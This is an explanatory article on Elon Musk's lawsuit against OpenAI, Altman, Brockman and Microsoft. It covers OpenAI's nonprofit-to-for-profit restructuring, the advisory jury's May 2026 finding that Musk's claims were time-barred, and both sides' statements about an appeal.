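# Musk's planned appeal against OpenAI and his claim that the verdict sets a "dangerous precedent"

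## The lawsuit up to the trial

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company he helped to found, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its main corporate backer, Microsoft. Musk alleges that he gave money to a charity and that the people running it turned it into a business for their own gain. All the defendants deny wrongdoing. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. Musk said he would appeal and called the ruling a dangerous precedent that undermines charitable giving in America. How far that can be true depends partly on what the case still covered at trial, and it was much smaller by then than when Musk filed it.

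### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, among them Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, thought that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026, sets out the undisputed history. The founders declared that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. They also undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left them some discretion over when to release their work for anyone to use. OpenAI (2025), in a motion asking the judge to end the case without a trial, quoted this clause from its original certificate of incorporation,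 along with the April 2020 version, which no longer mentions open source.

Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, gave about $38 million, including quarterly gifts of $5 million from 2016 until 2017 and $12.7 million towards office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. His gifts made up a little under 30% of the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI counted from all sources over those years. He gave through intermediaries, first YC.org, a charity that collected funds for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status, and later donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund pays in irrevocably, takes the tax deduction at once, and then recommends which charities the fund should give to.

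Press coverage often gives a larger total. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) gives "over $44 million", and Meyer's *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (2025) gives around $45 million. Eslinger's *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (2026) still used $45 million a week before the January ruling. These figures most likely date from early in the case, before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The judge's later figure was $38 million, which Musk accepted on the witness stand "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

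By 2017 the founders realized that OpenAI would need more money than donors were likely to give, and they disagreed about where to get it. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. In private notes from November, which came out in the lawsuit, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, but also that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from [Musk]". Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept contributing to the rent.

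In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could pay investors a return up to a cap. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and added $750 million in late 2024. Microsoft's returns were capped at $20 billion on its first investment, $12 billion on the second and $60 billion on the third, with the last cap rising by 20% a year from 2025.

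OpenAI replaced this arrangement on 28 October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and Microsoft received 27%, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the deal. By the time of the trial, the Foundation was worth about $200 billion, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026). OpenAI relied heavily on that figure to argue that its leaders had built one of the best-funded charities in the world.

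### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued in a California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. On 5 August 2024 he filed a new one in federal district court, and in November he expanded it to 26 claims and added Microsoft as a defendant. He had co-founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI turned him down.

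In November 2024 Musk made his first big request, a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025 because she considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She added that if they had, the balance would tip towards Musk, and she offered the parties an early trial. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Meyer that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert. Musk had no written contract with his co-founders and no gift agreement with conditions, so the evidence for any conditions was mainly in emails and OpenAI's founding documents.

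By OpenAI's count, the judge had dismissed thirteen of Musk's claims by October 2025, including breach of an express contract, racketeering, and claims he had tried to bring on the nonprofit's behalf. She postponed others, mostly antitrust claims, to a later stage, and they have not yet gone to trial. In October 2025, she made Musk choose between arguing that he had an implied contract with OpenAI and arguing unjust enrichment. He chose unjust enrichment, which ended his contract claim over the "founding agreement" at the centre of his original suit.

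Later that month OpenAI asked the judge to dispose of the four remaining claims against it: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (a variant based on breach of a duty of trust). In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let all four go to trial. She removed two of the three claims then pending against Microsoft and kept the third, for aiding and abetting. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that on 24 April, three days before jury selection, the judge granted Musk's request to "streamline" the case by dropping both fraud claims. He could therefore no longer win on the allegation that Altman and Brockman had lied to him to keep his donations coming.

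### The three claims and their deadlines

A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, and its holder must use it for that purpose. An ordinary donation to a charity does not create one. Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors, as an example, that a gift to a hospital to support research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk maintained that he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that he had given to support its general work. In closing arguments, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jurors that no testimony or document showed any restriction on his donations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

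The January ruling had helped Musk somewhat on this point. OpenAI had argued that money given to support a charity's existing mission is by nature a general gift. The judge disagreed, because a donation for "medical research" can create a trust even at a hospital that already does medical research. The trial would have to settle whether Musk had in fact attached his two terms. That question was part of what lawyers call the merits, or the substance of a claim. In this case, the merits were whether there was a charitable trust and whether OpenAI's leaders broke it.

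OpenAI had also argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because the state attorney general traditionally enforces charitable trusts and Musk had given up control of his money when he paid it to the intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. She read California law as letting a donor who created a charitable trust enforce it, even if the donor recommended the gift through a donor-advised fund. She wrote in the order, available on FindLaw, that ruling otherwise would greatly reduce the enforcement of such trusts. Musk now accuses her of weakening donors, but before the trial she had ruled for donors on a point that matters to many of them.

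Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone kept a benefit they should, in fairness, give back. For his aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft, Musk had to show that the company knew of a breach and substantially assisted it. His best evidence included an email from early 2018 in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Microsoft replied that it had checked carefully before investing and found no conditions on Musk's gifts.

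Each claim also had a deadline. A statute of limitations is the legal time limit for bringing a claim, and a claim brought after it is time-barred, however good it might be on the merits. The period starts to run at a moment called accrual. Normally that is when the last element of the wrong has occurred, but under California's discovery rule a claim does not accrue until the claimant knew, or had reason to suspect, that someone had wronged them. Counting back from the day Musk sued each defendant gives these dates:

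| Claim | Defendants | Date of suit | Time limit | Too late if the claim accrued before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023 came after all three dates, and Musk's lawyers based their case on it. The creation of the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first two investments came before them, so the defendants repeatedly raised what Musk had known in those years.

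### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk asked for between $65.50 billion and $109.43 billion from OpenAI and between $13.30 billion and $25.06 billion from Microsoft, all for himself, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). The upper figures add up to the $134 billion reported in headlines. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated OpenAI's part by multiplying the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions.

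On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) gave up any payment to himself in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* and set out five orders he would seek instead. He asked the court to hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments on safety and open research, with power to review future product releases and fundraising that affected those commitments. He also asked it to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their posts at the company. The two men would hand over their equity and other gains to the charity, as would everyone else who had profited from the conversion, including Microsoft. The fifth request, which Musk called the most fundamental, was to undo the restructuring and make OpenAI a nonprofit again.

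OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush" in a reply filed three days later. Its lawyers pointed out that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and that California law allows only directors, a certain number of members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal. They also noted that Musk had not tried to stop the final version of the restructuring before it closed. They argued persuasively that the January calculation could not show what Altman or Brockman owed. Wazzan had testified that the whole of the OpenAI gain he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, so Musk was now asking for the nonprofit to receive the sum that in January he had wanted it to pay.

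Musk named no sum in the April notice, which helps explain why the reported figures vary. Mekelburg and Burnson kept to the January maximum of $134 billion. The Decoder's *Musk updates OpenAI lawsuit to redirect potential $150B in damages*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, gives "more than $150 billion", and $180 billion also appears in coverage of the case. The figures probably vary because the first step of Wazzan's formula uses OpenAI's valuation. The January sum assumed a valuation of $500 billion, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft* predicted at the time that the claim would grow with the valuation. By April the valuation was $852 billion.

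### An advisory jury

The new requests also affected the form of the trial. On 16 April Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft told the judge that they accepted her proposal to try liability first and remedies afterwards. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) quotes their joint filing, in which they also agreed that the jury should sit "on an advisory basis for all counts". An advisory jury gives a verdict to guide the judge, who makes the binding decision. Musk's consent covered the fraud claims too, because they were still in the case. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers ordered the split the next day, although she had earlier indicated that she would not. She would decide any remedies without the jury.

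Nine jurors took their seats on 27 April and heard eleven days of testimony. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow their verdict but had said she probably would, according to Piedmont Exedra. The verdict form began with the filing deadlines, and the jurors were to stop there if they found all three claims late.

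## What the jury and the judge decided on 18 May 2026

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. They had reached a verdict by 10:23, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They agreed unanimously that Musk had waited too long to bring two of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and did not decide whether either claim was true.

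### The verdict form

The verdict form had eight questions. When the judge released the blank version, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the answers on timing could "short-circuit" the rest. They did, and the jurors answered only two questions, as MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported that night.

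Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, describes the completed verdict form. Question 1 was whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim. The jurors ticked "yes", so they skipped the question of whether anyone had breached a trust and went to Question 3, which was whether the unjust enrichment claim was also too late. They ticked "yes" again. Under the form's instructions, those two answers ended their work, and they did not need to find that the claim against Microsoft was late as well. The presiding juror skipped the remaining pages, then signed and dated the form.

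Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, counted three questions about the statute of limitations, which leaves three on liability and two on other defences. Chakraborty numbers only the first and third, so the order of the last five here is a likely reconstruction:

| Question | Jury's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Did Musk bring the charitable trust claim too late? | Yes |
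| 2. Did OpenAI, Altman or Brockman breach a charitable trust? | Not reached |
| 3. Did Musk bring the unjust enrichment claim too late? | Yes |
| 4. Did the OpenAI defendants unjustly enrich themselves? | Not reached |
| 5. Did Musk bring the claim against Microsoft too late? | Not reached |
| 6. Did Microsoft aid and abet a breach of trust? | Not reached |
| 7. Does laches bar Musk's claims? | Not reached |
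| 8. Do unclean hands bar Musk's claims? | Not reached |

Laches, which has no fixed period, is a defence against a claimant whose unreasonable delay put the defendant at a disadvantage. Unclean hands is a defence against a claimant who behaved badly in the same affair, and OpenAI based it on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk would therefore still have had to overcome both defences if the jurors had found his claims timely and true.

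Some early reports overstated the verdict. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) opened by saying the jury had "cleared" OpenAI and its leaders of breaching the trust, though it later explained that the deadline had decided the case. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors never got past the first question and also found for Microsoft because the claim against it was too late. But according to the two accounts of the completed form, they answered two questions, neither about Microsoft.

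### The discovery rule and the three dates

The judge had given the jurors 17 pages of instructions. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, they had to decide for each claim whether Musk knew, or should have known, before the cutoff date that he could bring it. Under this discovery rule, a claimant can run out of time to sue even if he was never sure that anyone had wronged him.

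Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, describes the rule as two steps. OpenAI first had to prove that the harm Musk complained of had occurred before the cutoff. If it did, Musk's claim was late unless he showed that, before the cutoff, he had not discovered the harm, knew of no facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have found such facts with reasonable diligence.

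One of the events the lawyers fought over took place in September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If he had reason by then to suspect everything he later sued over, his three years to sue for breach of charitable trust ended in September 2023. He sued on 5 August 2024, ten or eleven months late. He had only two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so that claim was almost two years late. He had three years to sue Microsoft but did not add the company to the case until 14 November 2024, about fourteen months late. Even if the court had counted from his first lawsuit, which he filed in state court in February 2024 and then withdrew, he would still have missed the September 2023 deadline.

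If Musk had no reason to suspect anything until December 2022, which is roughly his own account, the deadline would have been December 2024 for unjust enrichment and December 2025 for the other two claims. He would have filed all three in time, though the unjust enrichment claim by only four months.

Reports of the cutoff dates differ slightly. MLex's summary of the blank form gives August 2021 for both claims against the OpenAI defendants. Local News Matters, whose reporters worked from the instructions, gives 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. The second version is almost certainly right, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January that a two-year limit applied to unjust enrichment. California allows three years for fraud but two for unwritten obligations, and Musk's lawyers contributed to the ruling by conceding at the January hearing that this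 claim was of the unwritten kind. For the claim against Microsoft, Local News Matters gives 14 November 2021 in one place and 2022 in another. MLex gives 2021, which is three years before the filing date.

The discrepancy over unjust enrichment did not affect the result. The trust claim had the earliest cutoff of the three, and anyone who had reason to suspect something before August 2021 also had reason to suspect it before August 2022. Once the jurors had answered the first question, the other answer more or less followed, at least to the extent that both claims rested on the same conduct. This probably helps explain how the nine jurors finished in under two hours after eleven days of testimony.

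### What Musk knew, and when

OpenAI began its account of what Musk knew with the founders' talks about money in 2017. In an email that September, Musk worried that he was "just being a fool" who was paying for other people's startup. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial), he said that in 2017 he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled". He stopped his quarterly gifts that year.

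More documents date from after Musk left the board, and FindLaw's text of the January ruling gives the sequence. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet, a summary of the proposed deal, for the new for-profit subsidiary on 31 August 2018, and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk did not reply to either. Five days after the second, when the news was out, he asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI". Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment that July. The tweet followed in September 2020, the month Musk made his last payment towards OpenAI's rent. Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead trial lawyer, returned to the tweet "again and again", according to Local News Matters.

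Musk did not deny any of these events. He said that none of them had told him that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and he had an answer for each:

- In 2017 he had voiced his suspicions and his co-founders had reassured him, Altman directly and Brockman through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and whom the judge described as an OpenAI board member. Brockman's private notes from that November contain the prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".
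- In 2019 he understood that the subsidiary would cap its investors' returns, and he testified that a capped profit "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal". Altman had also written to him that the investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit".
- In 2020, after the tweet, Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit.

Musk said Microsoft's $10 billion investment changed his mind. According to his testimony, as summarized in Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, he heard in 2022 that the investment was coming and reasoned that Microsoft would not put in so much without expecting a large financial return. He concluded that OpenAI was now operating as a for-profit business. In his closing argument, Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, called this deal a "horse of a different color" from Microsoft's first two. Before the trial, Musk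 had dated his discovery to 2023, when OpenAI announced the deal publicly. Both dates fall after all three cutoffs.

The Daily Journal reported two arguments from Musk. One was that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal, so no claim could have accrued earlier. The other was that even if the breach came earlier, he did not know of it. The first was hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because Molo also told the jurors that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, when they moved its staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary. If that move was part of the breach, much of the breach was more than five years old when Musk sued, and he needed the second argument, which relies on the discovery rule.

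Musk had some good evidence for the second argument. The judge wrote in January that nothing suggested Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets had moved. The cap was "north of $250 billion", and the subsidiary had to reach it before the nonprofit received the residual returns. A donor who heard that profits were capped could easily imagine a much lower figure. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory" and OpenAI's public statements about the new structure "bare bones".

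The defendants had to argue both that Musk knew years earlier that he had a claim and that he never had one, because they had done nothing wrong. Local News Matters described this as delicate but not completely contradictory, which seems fair. A defendant can consistently say that there was no breach and that, if there was one, the claimant saw the signs of it long ago.

The evidence from 2017 looks too early to have started the limitations period by itself. OpenAI had no for-profit subsidiary then, so there was no conversion to sue over yet, and Musk's suspicion about what others might do later did not amount to discovery. That evidence is more useful as a sign that he was already wary when the term sheet and the draft announcement arrived. The documents from 2018 and 2019 are stronger evidence. He may not have known the size of the cap, but he knew that there was a for-profit arm and that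 it had investors. The test also includes what he could have found out with reasonable diligence, for example by replying to Altman's emails with questions or by asking Zilis.

The tweet is the hardest piece of evidence for Musk to explain. He wrote publicly that Microsoft had captured the charity he funded, almost a year before the earliest cutoff, so it is difficult for him to maintain that he knew of nothing that would make a reasonable person suspicious. According to notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, talked of needing to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk had used those notes before the trial to show that Microsoft knew about the breach, but they also suggest that his objection was already plain that autumn.

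Against this, Musk had Altman's reassuring text. How much weight it deserves is probably the closest question in the dispute over timing. If Altman misled him, it seems harsh to hold the delay against Musk. But by his own account Musk had suspected Altman since 2017, and a careful person might have wanted more than a text message from the man he suspected. The jurors did not explain how they saw the text. The form required only a "yes" or "no" on whether each claim was late, so their verdict does not identify the event that should have alerted Musk or include a finding on whether anyone had misled him.

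### Why the judge had sent the question to trial

OpenAI had tried twice to win on timing before any jury heard the case, first with a motion to dismiss and then with a request for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused both times. A judge can grant summary judgment only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, and must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial. Summary judgment is even harder to win when the dispute is about what a person had notice of. In the January ruling, she quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision under which the party seeking it in such a dispute has "an extremely difficult burden".

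OpenAI had argued that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late. It challenged the charitable trust claim on other grounds, Musk's right to sue and the purpose of his gifts, so the ruling does not decide whether that claim was late. However, the evidence of what Musk knew was largely the same for all the claims.

OpenAI argued that Musk must have known of the alleged fraud by either of two dates, 2017 or 2019. For 2017, it relied on his "swindled" testimony. Gonzalez Rogers found that this did not conclusively establish that Musk knew then that he could not rely on what Altman and Brockman told him, since they had repeatedly reassured him and he had gone on to give millions more. For 2019, OpenAI relied on the Tesla proposal, the term sheet, the draft announcement and Microsoft's first investment. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not been open with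 him about the extent of the changes. The judge found that these "competing narratives" left a real dispute about when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged fraud.

OpenAI argued that the unjust enrichment claim was late under either a two-year or a three-year limit because Musk last gave money in September 2020. But under the discovery rule, the period does not always start with the last payment. The judge wrote that the claim survived if Musk had no reason to discover it until 2023.

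Subburam takes her refusal to grant summary judgment as an early sign that the timing question was not straightforward. That is true, but the refusal does not show that the question was close. In January she had to give Musk the benefit of every reasonable doubt and decide only whether there was something to try. By May the jurors had seen him cross-examined about the term sheet and the tweet, and neither they nor the judge had to give him the benefit of the doubt. She could therefore find the evidence too disputed for summary judgment in January and sufficient for a verdict against him in May without contradicting herself.

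### The judge's decision

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. She had ruled before deliberations that the jury's answer on timing would also be advisory, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Michigan Public reported that she told the courtroom, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." Law360 quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also described the timing as a question of fact, which affects Musk's chances on appeal.

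These remarks carry more legal weight than they would after an ordinary jury trial. In an ordinary trial the jury decides the facts, and a judge who mentions substantial evidence is explaining why she will not disturb its finding. This jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision, and the finding that Musk sued too late is hers as well as the jury's. She gave it orally and told the parties she would follow it with a brief written ruling.

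The judge also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which the jurors had not reached. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, this claim, for aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, failed because the claim for the breach itself had failed. That reasoning is not quite obvious, because the jurors had found only that Musk sued too late, not that there was no wrong. But the cutoff for the Microsoft claim was 14 November 2021, three months after the cutoff for the trust claim, so if Musk had reason to suspect the breach before the earlier date, he also had reason to suspect it before the later one. He could still have argued that he did not know of Microsoft's part in it, though his tweet about OpenAI's capture would have made that hard to believe.

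The verdict interrupted a hearing on what the defendants might have to pay. Gonzalez Rogers had begun it that morning, and Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had testified for about an hour when the clerk came in with the note. The hearing did not resume, because all three claims had failed and there was no payment to calculate.

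## What Musk said after losing, and how OpenAI answered

Musk was not in the courtroom for the verdict. He had stayed away since his three days on the witness stand, and had flown to China the week before the verdict for President Trump's state visit, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He responded on his social network, X, while his lawyers and OpenAI's talked to reporters in Oakland.

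### Musk's posts on X

In one post on 18 May, Musk wrote that the judge and jury had "never actually ruled on the merits of the case", only on a "calendar technicality". He added that Altman and Brockman had made themselves rich "by stealing a charity", and that all that remained in doubt was "WHEN" they had done so. He also said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

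Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but that also means he could not cite the verdict to support his claim that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. His emphasis on "WHEN" was odd, since he lost on that question. If the answer was 2019, he had to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue.

In another post within a few hours of the verdict, Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge, who simply used the jury as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). He wrote that she had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could "keep the looting quiet for a few years".

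The fig leaf charge has a little truth in it, because the jury was advisory and the decision legally belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. But Musk had agreed to an advisory jury in April. She had also twice refused to end the case over timing before any jury heard it, which suggests she was not looking for a way to rule against him. According to WIRED, she questioned his motives throughout the trial, which may explain some of his anger. But she told the lawyers on 18 May that this had been "an important issue to be tried". Musk did not attack the jurors, although several of them had expressed unfavourable views of him before the court selected them.

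His remark about keeping the looting quiet does not fit the ruling well either. The discovery rule already protects claimants from wrongs that stay hidden, and Musk lost because he knew, or should have known, enough to sue years earlier. Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata made the same point, though not in response to the post, in The American Lawyer's interview *Litigators of the Week* (2026), published on 22 May. He said Musk had been "publicly complaining about Microsoft and OpenAI since at least 2020".

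### The Forbes interview

Musk made the charge in broader terms to Randall Lane, the chief content officer of Forbes, at the magazine's Innovation 250 celebration dinner in Palo Alto. *Musk Vows Appeal After Losing $150 Billion OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a Forbes newsletter dated 19 May, quotes him as saying "I think this is a dangerous precedent to set". If somebody can convert a nonprofit to a for-profit, he said, "that undermines all charitable giving in America". He also repeated that the jury had not ruled on the merits and that he would appeal.

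Forbes also ran a full article on the interview, with "dangerous precedent" in the headline. According to AllMind AI's *Elon Musk Interview*, an automated summary of that article, Musk declined to comment on the coming stock market listing of his rocket company, SpaceX. Forbes expected SpaceX to seek up to $75 billion at a valuation above $2 trillion. His silence probably means little, because US securities law restricts what executives can say before a listing. He did have a large business interest at the time, since SpaceX had bought his AI company, xAI, in February.

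On X, Musk complained that someone could loot a charity and escape if the lawsuit came too late, which concerns the deadline that decided his case. But he spoke to Lane as though the court had approved converting a nonprofit into a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the conversion was lawful, and WIRED pointed out on the day of the decision that it creates no formal precedent.

Musk had made the same prediction before the verdict. When one of his own lawyers asked him on the witness stand in April what the case was about, he said it was "actually very simple" and that "it's not OK to steal a charity". If looting a charity were acceptable, he said, "the entire foundation of charitable giving will be destroyed" (Jamali and Hays, *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long*, 2026). He also predicted that the defendants would try to make the lawsuit "very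 complicated", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had used the same language in his opening statement. "We are here today because the defendants in this case stole a charity," he told the jurors, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). In a headline on *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026), from the first week of the trial, Musk says of OpenAI that "they stole it".

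Musk made this claim in April as a warning about what would follow if a court found such conduct acceptable. The court did not decide whether it was acceptable, but Musk repeated the warning without that condition. His words to Lane therefore reflect the case he had wanted to win more than the decision he lost.

"Stole" is also a contested description. Musk testified, Legum reported, that he gave OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding" and that it used the money to build an $800 billion for-profit company. But the charity still exists, and its stake in that company was worth about $200 billion at the time of the trial. Musk's stronger complaint is that the charity should have kept a larger stake, or the whole company, and that insiders took the rest. Brockman testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion. Whether he and the others made such gains improperly was part of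 the unjust enrichment claim, but the jurors did not reach that question.

### Technical or substantive

Reports differ slightly on what Molo said about an appeal. WIRED quotes him telling the judge, "Our intention is to appeal." GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* reports secondhand that he reserved the right to appeal but had not decided how to proceed. He could easily have said both, because a lawyer can intend to appeal before deciding how to do it.

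Molo called the decision "technical" because the jury had not determined the substance of Musk's allegations, Local News Matters reported. He said he respected the jury's decision but there were strong grounds for appeal, which he did not specify, and he expected to ask for an early one. Mekelburg, Poritz and Metz also noted in *Musk loses case against Altman over OpenAI's overhaul* that Musk and his lawyers vowed to appeal without explaining what they would argue.

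"It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters, according to WIRED. He said the jury had found that Musk brought his claims too late because he was "sitting on them to use them as a weapon of a competitor".

Each side was partly right. The finding has substance in that the jurors heard eleven days of testimony, much of it about what Musk knew and when, and reached a conclusion about that. But it does not settle whether OpenAI's leaders did anything wrong, which is what Molo meant by "technical". WIRED and The Philadelphia Inquirer also used the word "technicality" in their own reporting.

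Savitt's explanation of why Musk was late goes beyond the verdict. The jurors only had to find that Musk should have known he had a claim, not that he actually knew or that he waited deliberately. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether they thought he was honest but careless or was plotting.

Another of Savitt's statements that day has the same problem. Jamali and Hays reported that he said the jury had decided Musk was lying in his testimony about OpenAI's origins. The verdict form had no question about whether any witness lied. The jurors may well have disbelieved Musk, and their quick verdict is consistent with that, but their two answers were about timing and don't show whether they did.

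Savitt gave a better reason for doubting Musk in his interview with The American Lawyer. He said that only Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had made false promises to him in 2017 and 2018 about OpenAI's future structure, and that every other witness who addressed the point, including those Musk had called, contradicted him. This is a serious weakness in Musk's account, though Brockman's private notes from November 2017 give it some support.

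Savitt's colleague Sarah Eddy made the most careful argument that the verdict reflected the merits of the case as well as its timing. She told The American Lawyer that the defence on timing "largely overlapped" with the defence on the merits. OpenAI argued on both points that Musk had long known the mission would take billions of dollars and had pushed for a for-profit company under his control. If so, he had reason to suspect early on that OpenAI would not remain a purely donor-funded charity, and he could hardly have given his money on the condition that it would. Eddy said the evidence supported this argument and "the jury agreed".

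The jury agreed with half of it. The same emails can be evidence on two questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. A juror who believed that OpenAI broke a charitable trust in 2019, and that Musk saw enough at the time to sue over it, would have voted as all nine did.

### The charge about charitable giving

Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, made a version of Musk's claim about precedent that does not depend on the law. He suggested to reporters that other founders might now raise money as a nonprofit, add a for-profit company once they needed to grow, and get rich from it. He called this "a brand new formula for Silicon Valley", according to Reuters' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk’s lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*.

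This is more plausible than what Musk told Lane, since founders can copy a strategy that worked whether or not a court has approved it. But it is a prediction about other people's behavior, and Toberoff gave no example of a startup that planned to do it. His other remarks that day were mostly about continuing the case. He summed up Musk's position in one word, "appeal", and compared the defeat to the Siege of Charleston and the Battle of Bunker Hill, which the Americans lost in a war they went on to win.

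On 18 May, OpenAI's representatives talked about Musk and did not directly answer the charge about charitable giving. They came closest four days later, when The American Lawyer asked how they had dealt with his line about stealing a charity without seeming to play down OpenAI's mission. Eddy replied that Musk's "quip turned the truth on its head". She said the for-profit partnerships he called stealing were what made the mission feasible. Savitt added that some nonprofits cannot achieve their missions on donations alone, that "one sees this across the industrial and economic landscape", and that AI was a textbook example because it needs so much capital.

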